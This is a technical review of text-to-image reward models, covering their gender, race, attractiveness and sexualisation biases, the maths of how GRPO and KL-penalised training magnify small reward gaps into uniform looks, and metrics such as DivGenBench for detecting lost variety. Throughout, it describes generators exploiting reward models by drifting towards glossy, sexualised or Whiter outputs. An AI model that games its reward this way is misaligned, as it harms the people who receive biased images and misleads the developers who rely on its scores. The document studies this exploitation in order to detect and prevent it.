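| Reward model used for training | Score gap | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
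| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The sign of the score gap predicted the direction of the change in all five cases, but its size did not reliably predict how far the generator moved. HPSv2.1's preference for women was less than a seventh as large as that of the model trained to prefer them, yet HPSv2.1 shifted the generator slightly further. This may be because HPSv2.1 also rewards features that the generator tends to draw together with women. A small gap in a matched-pair audit is therefore not enough to show that training will be safe.

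Cai and colleagues also checked whether these preferences came from the human choices in the training data. In HPSv2's data, people favoured images of men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough comparisons. In PickScore's data, they favoured women for 11 of 18. Each reward model leans the same way as its training data, although 11 of 18 is close enough to even that it could be chance.

### Race, gender and sexualised images

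*Bias at the End of the Score* combines scoring of matched images with noise optimisation. For the scoring test, the researchers used three datasets in which similar pictures show people of different races and genders. They scored each picture under several prompts and, for each reward model, dataset and prompt, fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

If race and gender didn't affect a reward model's scores, the last three coefficients would be close to zero, but many were not. On one dataset of faces, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. Reward models tended to score women higher for jobs that are mostly female in US labour statistics, and men higher for mostly male ones. The pattern was weaker in pictures with more context, such as uniforms and workplaces. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest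 and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described someone with an insult such as "dishonest", so a positive stereotype can't explain the ranking.

The matched pictures still differed in small ways, such as earrings or facial hair. The ranking may also depend on the image set. When Cai and colleagues scored FLUX images of people doing everyday activities, HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 both gave White people slightly lower scores than the average across seven ethnic groups. Xu's earlier skin-tone audit found a similar reversal for the LAION predictor between synthetic portraits and real photographs. Developers should therefore repeat a demographic audit on images from the generator they plan to train.

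Audits without matched pictures are even harder to interpret. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports that web images with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to get a LAION score of at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. This matters to anyone who filters training data with this score, but the gap may partly reflect differences in the photographs' style or in how professional they are.

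*Bias at the End of the Score* used an optimisation test to check whether raising the score changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. The researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor". They then ran ReNO for 100 steps on three one-step generators. To classify race, they compared each image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of portraits of people who had stated their own race. Of the images that initially showed non-White people, 89.2% changed to White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

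The generators' own biases might explain some of this. If a generator usually draws doctors as White, any disturbance to the carefully chosen noise could return it to that default. The researchers also optimised the noise to lower the score instead of raising it. This disturbs the noise too, but non-White people mostly remained non-White, so the reward seems to drive much of the change.

The classifier is a bigger concern. Because HPS is built on CLIP, raising its score may alter features that CLIP associates with race more than features that a viewer would notice. ImageReward's 76.1% is somewhat less open to this objection because ImageReward starts from BLIP. Having people label a sample of the images would help check for this problem.

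The team tested for sexualised output with a separate set of prompts, such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". They used a classifier to detect sexual content and also measured the share of the visible person that was bare skin. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The researchers acknowledge that a content classifier may flag women more readily than men in similar pictures, but the increase in bare skin was also 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

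The researchers did not fine-tune a generator, so these figures don't predict what a trained model would produce, especially if the training includes a KL penalty. The probe is most useful as an early warning. A developer who sees nudity increase when optimising for PickScore should measure it throughout any later training run.

### Do the annotators' instructions matter?

ImageReward showed the weakest preference for attractiveness of the five preference-trained models. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* suggests that its annotation instructions may be the reason. PickScore's data came from people told to click the image they personally preferred. *Human Preference Score v2* asked annotators to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to place a more attractive, less distorted image above one that matched the prompt better. For ImageReward,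 Xu and colleagues required annotators to keep their rankings consistent with their earlier ratings for prompt match and fidelity.

The instructions are more similar than this suggests. ImageReward's guidelines also usually put fidelity ahead of prompt match, and described images with the top fidelity rating as "beautiful and coordinated pictures".

The user study supports part of the explanation, since people favoured attractive faces less when asked about fidelity. But nobody has shown that this difference carries over into a reward model. ImageReward also differs from PickScore and HPSv2.1 in its underlying network, its images and its annotators, and it was trained on far fewer comparisons than PickScore. Any of these differences could explain the lower correlation.

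Other results also count against a simple link between the wording of annotators' instructions and bias. In the test by Guo and colleagues, PickScore followed prompts for unattractive images more often than ImageReward did, although PickScore's annotators had the most personal instruction. Optimising for ImageReward also changed most non-White people to White, so its weak preference for attractive faces did not prevent racial bias.

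A direct test would be to have two groups of annotators rank the same images, one by fidelity and the other by aesthetic preference, then train the same network on each set of rankings and repeat the face edits. An easier but less controlled test would be to compare HPSv3 with HPSv3++, which uses a newer annotation protocol. Ma and colleagues had annotators for HPSv3++ judge prompt match and aesthetic quality separately. They told them to judge aesthetic quality by realism and correct structure, and listed over-smoothed skin as a fault. If HPSv3++ responds less than HPSv3 to the same face edits, the annotation instructions become a more likely explanation, though other differences between the two models could also be responsible.

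## Why training turns a small preference into a uniform look

Cai and colleagues' video experiment showed that a reward model's slight preference can greatly change a generator's output. One reason is that the odds of generating one look rather than another change exponentially with the gap between their scores. GRPO also enlarges small gaps before using them. Training for the highest average score can reduce variety even when the reward model has no bias.

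### From a score gap to a change in odds

With R as the reward score, the KL-penalised objective for each prompt is

J(π) = E_π[R(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the generator π that maximises it, define a new distribution that reweights the base model's images:

p*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* into the objective gives

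J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p*)

The first term is the same for every generator. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals p*. The optimum is therefore p*, the base model's distribution with each image's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled.

Now split the reward into true quality Q and bias b, so that R = Q + b. For two equally good looks, A and B, the quality terms cancel:

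odds of A to B after training = odds in the base model × exp((b_A − b_B)/β)

He and colleagues give the general form of this ratio for pairs of images. It also holds for whole looks under the simplifying assumption that every image with a given look gets the same score.

Suppose the reward model gives a glossy cup 0.02 more than an equally good flat poster. The figures in this table are illustrative.

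| β | Odds multiplied by | Glossy share, starting from 50% | Glossy share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.005 | 55 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.002 | 22,026 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These values of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the scores. On HPSv2.1, a gap of 0.02 would be about 30% of the gain from Xue and colleagues' whole training run on FLUX.

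The same formula amplifies real differences in quality, which is the purpose of the training, but it uses only the total difference in reward, whether that comes from quality or bias. If the flat poster were better by 0.01 and the bias towards gloss were 0.03, the glossy picture would still score 0.02 higher, and it would come to dominate the outputs just as quickly despite being worse.

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output some probability if the base model does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that with a weak penalty the optimum is a collapsed distribution. Both papers use the same formula, but the second conclusion matters more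 to someone using the generator, because an output with non-zero probability can still be very rare. In the last row of the table, the flat poster would appear about once in 22,000 images, starting from even odds.

The penalty allows this because dropping a look increases it by only a limited amount. *TMPO* (2026) notes that the usual direction of the KL divergence adds nothing for an output that the generator never makes, however common it is in the reference distribution. If the generator drops a flat poster that used to appear half the time and switches entirely to gloss, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.005 the penalty is 0.0035, less than the 0.01 gain in average reward. The opposite direction of the divergence would make the penalty infinite. However, GX-Chen and colleagues warn that swapping one direction for the other doesn't guarantee variety, because the new optimum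 can also concentrate on one look.

These calculations describe where training is heading. Real runs usually stop earlier, so the shares in the table are not forecasts.

### How GRPO enlarges trivial gaps

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so trivial gaps can become large advantages. Suppose four images score 0.309, 0.310, 0.310 and 0.311. The standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

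The effect is weaker when images in the group differ in other ways. If the first image is badly broken and scores 0.250, the four advantages become about −1.73, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.60, and the last image's lead over the two middle ones shrinks from 1.4 to 0.04. Real flaws can therefore mask a small bias early in training. Once the generator rarely makes broken images, the bias may account for much of the remaining difference in scores, and the division restores its full effect. This could help explain why images often improve at first and deteriorate later.

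*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". It reports that HPSv2 and UnifiedReward often give nearly identical scores to similar images from one prompt, and shows that the update grows as the standard deviation of the scores shrinks. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges random scoring errors, but those tend to cancel out over many groups, while a bias pushes the updates in the same direction every time.

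Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty. For a single prompt, it has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.0007, a nominal β of 0.04 acts like a β of about 0.00003 on the original scores. The standard deviation changes during training, so this describes the balance at one moment, not the final result.

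One experiment counts against narrow score spreads as the main cause of lost variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DRIFT, a training method that generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps a cluster of similar ones. The scores within these clusters are closer together, so the illusory-advantage account would predict a greater loss of variety. However, at the same reward, the clusters preserved 9% to 31% more diversity, depending on the measure, than groups chosen for widely spread scores. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that clustering removes extreme scores that would otherwise narrow the output too quickly.

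This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, whose main concern was image quality. The clustered images also resembled each other in content, so the experiment changed more than the spread of scores. Still, the result suggests that dividing by a small spread explains oversaturated or unnaturally dark images better than it explains the loss of variety.

### Sharp peaks in the score

Reward gradients show how to change every part of an image to raise its score, so they can find flaws that sampling alone would rarely reach. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If gᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to value i, moving every value by a tiny amount ε in its favourable direction raises the score by approximately

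ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

Changes that may each be invisible can add up to a large one. The resulting image may look unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. He et al. call such images adversarial solutions and give extreme saturation and visual noise as examples. The fine-grained noise the Pinterest team saw after ReFL training fits this description.

All the pictures come from the same weights, so fine-tuning can't fit a separate pattern to each one. It probably favours textures and palettes that raise the score under many prompts, so a sharp peak in the score would appear as a shared style.

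Generators can also converge on one style without reward gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor using AlignProp, which follows reward gradients, and DDPO, which does not. At aesthetic scores of about 7, images from both methods had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. They judged this by eye from a small set of examples, but it suggests that reward gradients explain the speed of the damage and the noisy textures better than they explain the uniform look.

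### Losing variety with a fair reward

Suppose the reward measures quality perfectly, with zero bias. As β approaches zero, p* still puts all its probability on the image with the highest score, even if thousands of others are almost as good. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore argue that diversity can collapse even with a perfect reward. Their result assumes that a single image has the highest score.

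If several images tie for the highest score, the formula preserves their relative odds from the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this also preserves the base model's imbalances. If the base model draws one good look 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, training with equal rewards does not push them toward an even split, whatever the value of β.

The learning process can still favour the more common of two equally good looks. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple learner with one adjustable number for each possible outcome. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, training without a penalty changes the odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

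d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose look A appears 50% of the time, look B 30%, and poor images 20%. Both looks receive a reward of 1 and poor images receive 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both looks have an advantage of 0.2. A gains on B at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, although they are equally good. A's larger share then makes its next update larger too.

If every outcome earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the equation from Sinha and colleagues would predict no change. They therefore go too far when they call this collapse inevitable and say that it doesn't depend on unequal rewards. In the example, A's gains also slow as the poor images disappear, because the average approaches 1. An image generator also shares its weights across all outcomes, so reinforcing one picture changes the probability of many others.

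Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a program to move across a square and stop at any point, with a reward that had four equally high peaks. On average over five runs, GRPO put all the probability on one peak. When the researchers divided each reward by a measure of how crowded its surroundings were, each peak received between 24% and 26% of the probability.

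The collapsed program did better on the reward it was trained on, averaging 6.96 compared with 4.59, because it stopped closer to the top of its peak. It also seems to have collapsed to the same peak every time, which suggests that the geometry of the task or the program's initial behaviour determined which peak it reached.

A simulation by He and colleagues is closer to image generation. They trained a small diffusion model on clusters of points, several of which had high rewards. DDPO with a weak KL penalty collapsed severely, while a strong penalty prevented it from raising the reward. The task was much simpler than making pictures, but the researchers knew exactly which clusters had high rewards, so a hidden preference for gloss can't explain the collapse.

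Sampling makes lost looks hard to recover. If each image has a 1% chance of showing a look, a group of 24 images will not show it about 79% of the time, and such a group gives the algorithm no direct information about that look. Liu, Li and colleagues make the same point about the KL penalty, which they estimate from the generator's own samples. Once a look stops appearing, the penalty no longer produces a signal to bring it back.

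### The reward model chooses the look

Training without a strong penalty can explain why one look takes over, but not why that look is so often glossy or brightly lit. The reward model's bias helps to explain this, just as it predicted the direction of the gender shifts in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues saw oversaturated images after training on HPSv2 and unnaturally dark ones after training on UnifiedReward. The brighter HPSv2 results and dimmer PickScore results in *Follow-Your-Preference++* also fit this explanation.

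In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found two more examples in DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores Stable Diffusion's compressed representation of an image rather than the finished pixels. They used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a fast version of Flow-GRPO and tracked PickScore as a held-out metric, meaning a score not used in training. Both scores rose together early on, but later PickScore stopped rising or fell.

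By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention them. It also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic or photographic picture. The team noticed that the reward model, DiNa-LRM, tended to give higher scores to images with people, which would explain the added figures. They don't report testing whether it also favoured anime or illustration. They give examples of both patterns but don't count how often either occurred.

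Adding a person is the more serious of the two drifts because it changes the content of the scene. An anime picture can be a valid answer to a prompt that leaves the style open, although it is a problem if every such prompt produces one. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that a KL penalty and tighter clipping delayed the drift in Flow-GRPO, which is consistent with the exponential formula. Neither measure removes the preference from the reward model.

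Ban and colleagues saw the opposite drift, towards photorealism. They used different generators and reward models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the winning style depends on the reward. DiNa-LRM learned from about 800,000 comparisons in the dataset behind HPSv3, which used real photographs as examples of high quality, so the training data alone may not determine the winning style. Scoring photographic and anime versions of the same scenes with DiNa-LRM and HPSv3 would show whether DiNa-LRM's underlying network introduced the preference for anime.

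If the reward model favours gloss, repeated training runs should converge on glossy images, even for unrelated prompts. An objective that concentrates probability may reduce variety within each prompt even when the reward is fair, but the resulting look may differ between prompts or runs. Shared weights could make these two causes harder to tell apart by spreading the style learned on one prompt to others.

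Experiments with ordinary reward models can't separate the effect of the reward model's bias from that of the training objective. When Liu, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, one diversity score fell from 0.75 to 0.38 without a KL penalty and to 0.42 with one. PickScore is itself biased, so either cause, or both, could have produced the drop.

### Explanations that place the cause elsewhere

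An early account by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues uses "bias" for properties of the learner, not for a reward model's preference for certain images. *Inductive bias* refers to assumptions built into a learning method. They argued that most methods ignore the step-by-step structure of denoising because they score only the finished image. *Primacy bias* is a learner's tendency to overfit its earliest experiences.

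To address the first problem, they trained a second network, the critic, to estimate a reward at every denoising step. To study the second, they periodically reset some of the critic's neurons and checked how well gains on one reward carried over to others. Resetting the active neurons reduced over-optimisation, while resetting the dormant ones made it worse. They concluded that primacy bias is mainly in the active neurons and that dormant neurons help limit over-optimisation. The resulting method is TDPO-R.

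This evidence comes from one kind of training system. Standard GRPO and reward-gradient methods have no such critic, yet they also over-optimise. Resetting active neurons in the generator's own trainable layers erased what it had learned. Primacy bias may therefore make over-optimisation worse in some systems, but it can't be the general cause.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, blame giving every denoising step the same final reward. Early steps work on little more than noise, so they are only weakly connected to the final score. Late steps can change only fine detail, which they may exaggerate for slightly more reward. Their method, SGPO, uses the preference reward only in the middle stage. It rewards early steps for leaving the noise quickly and encourages late steps to converge stably. SGPO raised reward scores by about 27% and diversity by 8.5%.

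Repeating the final reward over the whole sequence makes it harder to tell which steps were responsible for a good image, but in the standard policy-gradient formula it still gives the correct average direction for raising the final score. The repetition adds noise to the learning signal without changing which images the reward model prefers. ReFL also over-optimises, although it backpropagates through a single late step and doesn't repeat the reward. SGPO's results don't isolate the cause, because the method adds an exploration term and restrains the late steps at the same time. Timing may influence whether a generator exploits composition or fine texture, but it doesn't explain where the preference comes from.

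In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable score varied between prompts. Many reward-gradient methods nevertheless minimise a loss of the form C − R(x), with the same target C for every prompt. The team argues that this pushes some prompts past their natural limit and encourages shortcuts.

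The constant disappears when the algorithm calculates the gradient, so it can't be responsible by itself. A more plausible argument is that training keeps optimising on prompts that have little real quality left to gain. GRPO compares only images from the same prompt, which partly avoids the problem of ceilings that differ between prompts, but it can still amplify the small differences that remain.

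Ba and colleagues also argue that reward models with low accuracy are easier to exploit. CLIP was the least accurate of their four reward models at predicting human choices. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. But accuracy on ordinary image pairs is an incomplete guide. HPSv3 averaged 74.8% across four test sets in Liu, Yang and colleagues' comparison, and PickScore 69.5%, but PickScore did far better than HPSv3 in Guo and colleagues' test with prompts for unattractive images.

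### An experiment to separate the causes

A useful experiment would need a reward with a known bias that the researchers could switch off. They could choose prompts that specify the objects but not the finish, and a base model that draws both glossy and flat versions. An object detector would give every correct image the same score, and the researchers would add a gloss bonus of +0.02, 0 or −0.02. They would train several copies of the model under each condition, with and without a KL penalty, then measure the share of glossy images and the diversity among images for each prompt.

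| Change to the training | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Reverse the gloss bonus | The winning finish also reverses, so the biased reward chose it |
| Remove both the bonus and the KL penalty | Variety still falls, so the objective or the learning process reduces it without a gloss bias |
| Stop dividing by the group's spread, but keep the average update size the same | The finish drifts less, so GRPO's division was amplifying the bias |
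| Apply the final reward only to the middle denoising steps | The finish drifts less, so repeating the reward contributed |
| Use reward gradients with a differentiable version of the same reward | New textures or noise appear, so gradients are finding sharp peaks |

The researchers would first have to check that the detector is neutral, since glossy objects might be easier to recognise. An experiment by He and colleagues illustrates the risk. They rewarded a generator only for legible writing in its images, and it produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. A blurred background may make writing easier to read.

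The comparisons should use versions of the generator with equal detector scores. Otherwise, a method that learns slowly could appear to preserve variety just because it has changed the generator less.

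## Detecting over-optimisation and loss of variety

Developers can't detect over-optimisation from the training reward, because it rises both when images improve and when the generator exploits a bias. They can't detect a loss of variety from it either, because it scores one image at a time. They should therefore take other measurements on the base model and repeat them throughout training.

| What to measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
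|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Whether training is raising the score | Whether the images are better |
| Held-out metrics | Gains that exist only on the training reward | Biases that both scores share; sameness between images |
| Within-prompt diversity | Near-copies from different random seeds | A single finish across many prompts |
| Variety across prompts | One style or face for prompts that request different ones | Near-copies within each prompt |
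| Blind human comparison | Differences that people notice | Tastes that raters share with the reward model |

### When the scores diverge

In a typical failure, the training reward rises throughout the run, while a held-out metric rises at first, levels off and then falls. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports this divergence for several training tasks. When generators were rewarded for legible text, over-optimisation began around the middle of training. After that, the text stayed correct, but the scenes became sparse and repetitive and matched their prompts less well.

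Zhang, Zhang and colleagues plot another reward model's score against the training reward, a test they call *cross-reward generalisation*. They trained on HPSv2 and tested with PickScore, then did the reverse. If the curve flattens or bends down as the training reward grows, the generator is probably over-optimising. Plotting scores against training time instead can make a slow method look safe. When they made DDPO update its weights 50 times as often, it learned faster, but the other reward models' scores were worse at the same training reward.

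In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) also compare generators at equal reward. They train each configuration three times and evaluate the first checkpoint in each run that reaches a chosen score.

A held-out score can fall without a drop in quality. PickScore seems to favour more muted colours than HPSv2 does, so it might fall when training on HPSv2 makes images brighter, even if people like the images as much as before. A held-out score can also rise while the images get worse, which is harder to notice.

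### Held-out scores that miss the damage

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone, using DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300 steps each. Q-Align, in the table, is an image-quality scorer built on a multimodal language model.

| Metric | FLUX | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
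|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (training reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Q-Align | 4.922 | 4.930 | 4.969 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 6.068 | 5.888 |
| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.283 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |

GenEval fell by 14 to 15 percentage points, so the generators drew the requested content correctly much less often. A developer who checked only ImageReward, PickScore and Q-Align would have seen almost no sign of damage. Xue and colleagues' own DanceGRPO run on FLUX also lowered GenEval, so the problem isn't specific to one team's setup.

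Held-out reward models can fail to detect damage because they share biases with the training reward. If both give glossy images higher scores, both scores can rise as the pictures get glossier and worse. Adding more reward models with the same bias would produce more agreement but little new evidence.

The preference for attractive faces is one such shared bias. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* compares an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, with an unattractive one of similar structure from GPT-Image-2, released in 2026. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older generator's face higher, despite its visible flaws. Four reward models can therefore make the same mistake, but the researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

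Researchers also differ on which metrics count as held out. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) used one version of an aesthetic predictor to build its training signal and another version, with a smaller network, as a held-out metric. The two versions probably reward many of the same image features, so this mainly tests whether the gain depends on one particular network.

Passaro and colleagues apply a stricter rule. They don't count a metric as held out if its image encoder is the same as the one used in the training signal, or closely related to it. For a method trained with features from DINO, a network that learns from unlabelled images, they also exclude results from its successor, DINOv2. Applying the rule requires judgement. They kept one CLIP-based metric for a method trained with another CLIP network because the two networks had learned from different data. The rule also doesn't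 account for shared human tastes. HPSv2 and ImageReward use different networks, but the people who rated their training images may have liked the same things.

Developers can reduce this problem by measuring the biases that their audit found. If the reward model favours saturated colour and attractive faces, they can track average saturation and predicted attractiveness on prompts that request neither. They should also test whether images contain what the prompt specifies, using a benchmark such as GenEval. If they use one metric to choose which checkpoint to release, they should keep another for the final evaluation, because the chosen checkpoint may have scored well on the first partly by luck.

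### Variety within one prompt

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes *semantic collapse*, where the content becomes unrecognisable, from *diversity collapse*, where the images become alike. It checks for semantic collapse with preference models and for diversity collapse by measuring distances between images.

The usual measure starts with several images made from one prompt. A network turns each image into an embedding e, and the diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs:

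Div = average over all pairs of [ 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ]

He and colleagues measure diversity as one minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity between image embeddings. Three images with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a diversity of 0.2, and identical images have a diversity of zero. *DreamSim diversity* uses embeddings from DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity.

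Passaro and colleagues measured loss of variety while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise its GenEval score. At each checkpoint, they generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts. Within the first 30 steps, ImageReward, which the training did not use, rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while DreamSim diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward later reached about 1.2, and diversity settled at around half its original value. A second set of prompts showed the same pattern in the first 30 steps. A developer waiting for ImageReward to fall would have missed the loss of diversity. Most of the loss came that early, so the first diversity check needs to as well.

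Some loss of diversity can be harmless, because part of a base model's diversity can come from mistakes such as wrong objects or malformed hands. One way to separate this from a real loss is to measure diversity before and after training only among images that pass a content check. If diversity among these images still falls, the generator has lost valid ways of depicting the prompt.

Another common measure, the *Vendi Score*, estimates the effective number of different images in a set. It puts the similarities between all pairs of n images into a matrix, divides the matrix by n, and calculates its eigenvalues λᵢ:

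Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The score is 1 if all the images are the same and n if they have nothing in common. Eight images made up of four copies each of two completely different pictures would score 2.

Diversity measures sometimes disagree. In one comparison on PickScore in *RefMix* (2026), three measures rose while a fourth, which also takes the reward into account, fell slightly. Their scales also depend on the embedding. For the same base model and prompts, Passaro and colleagues got a DreamSim diversity of 0.302 with one version of the network and 0.405 with another. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same embedding, prompts and sampler settings.

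If a training method rewards diversity, the measure it uses for that reward is no longer held out for evaluation. Liu, Li and colleagues used DreamSim in training, so they also reported the Vendi Score and two other diversity measures.

In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) compared the Vendi Score with human judgements of diversity. They collected 24,591 human annotations comparing sets of images from five generators. When people considered one set more diverse, the Vendi Score was also higher for that set about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% when the number of variants people counted, such as different colours of apple, differed by more than four between the two sets.

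This makes a halving of diversity much more convincing than a difference of a few per cent between two training methods. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For example, the embeddings that best matched human judgements on images from real generators performed poorly on sets in which the background changed but the animal stayed the same.

### DivGenBench: variety across prompts

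A generator can produce many compositions for each prompt and still give all of them the same glossy finish. Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to detect this kind of uniformity. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the prompts vary | Measure | More variety means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Portraits with 3 ages, 6 ethnicities, 2 genders and 40 features | Identity Divergence Score (IDS) | A lower score |
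| Style | 27 art styles applied to various scenes | Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) | A higher score |
| Layout | Two to five objects from 80 classes | Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) | A higher score |
| Tone | 18 keywords for saturation, contrast and brightness | Photographic Variance Score (PVS) | A higher score |

For the identity score, ArcFace, a face-recognition network, turns each generated face into an embedding v of 512 numbers. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces:

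IDS = average over all pairs of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Style coverage compares generated images with a reference set of paintings from WikiArt, a large online collection. A network that recognises artistic style finds the painting nearest to each generated image. The program counts the different paintings found and estimates how many it would find with unlimited generated images. For example, if 100 images lead to 63 different paintings, the estimate is that about 100 could be found, assuming each of those is equally likely to be the nearest. Coverage is this estimate divided by the size of the reference set.

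Even real paintings would not reach the whole collection, so the final score compares the two:

ASC = coverage of generated images / coverage of a separate set of real paintings

FLUX's score of 0.179 therefore means that its images covered about 18% as much of the collection as real paintings did.

The layout score compares images made from the same prompt. A detector draws a box around each requested object, and an algorithm pairs the boxes across two images to maximise their overlap. The overlap of a pair is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

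similarity = sum of the overlaps of paired boxes / larger number of boxes

SDI = 1 − average similarity over all pairs of images

The program then averages the result over all prompts. Suppose a prompt asks for two boats and the generator makes three images. In the first two images, the paired boats overlap by 0.8 and 0.6, so the similarity is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. If the other two pairs of images have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, the average similarity is 0.4 and the SDI for this prompt is 0.6.

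For tone, the program records each image's average saturation s, average brightness v and contrast c, where contrast is the standard deviation of its grey values. It then adds up how much each of these varies across all the images:

PVS = std(s) + std(v) + std(c)

The next table gives the results for the same three generators as before.

| Measure | FLUX | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
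| IDS (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| ASC | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| SDI | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| PVS | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Variety fell on every measure. Flow-GRPO reduced FLUX's style coverage by about three quarters and its tonal range by more than half. These reductions were much larger than DanceGRPO's, although Flow-GRPO's HPSv2.1 score was only 0.006 higher. Chen and colleagues took Flow-GRPO's settings from a configuration for PickScore, so this comparison doesn't show that it is the worse algorithm in general.

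They also asked 20 people which of five generators best showed the requested variety without repeating itself, using 20 prompt templates per dimension. An equal split would give each generator 20%. For tone, people chose FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. These shares support the automatic scores, though they aren't head-to-head win rates because they also depend on the other two generators.

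### What DivGenBench leaves out

Only the layout score compares images made from the same prompt. A generator that returned the same picture every time it was given a prompt, whatever the random seed, could still get excellent scores on the other three, as long as its pictures differed between prompts. Those three scores mostly measure whether the generator still produces different images for different prompts. DreamSim diversity measures the variation within each prompt, so developers need both kinds of measure.

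The formulas for identity, style and tone also don't check each image against its prompt. If a generator made bright images for "dimly lit" prompts and dim ones for bright prompts, its tonal score could stay the same. A test of prompt-following should therefore accompany the benchmark.

The layout score has a different weakness, which is that counting errors can look like variety. Suppose one image shows two boats, as requested, and another shows the same two boats in the same places plus two extra ones. The similarity is only 2/4. The GenEval score, which includes counting, fell after both training runs. If the trained generators also miscounted more often on DivGenBench, the layout scores would understate how repetitive they had become.

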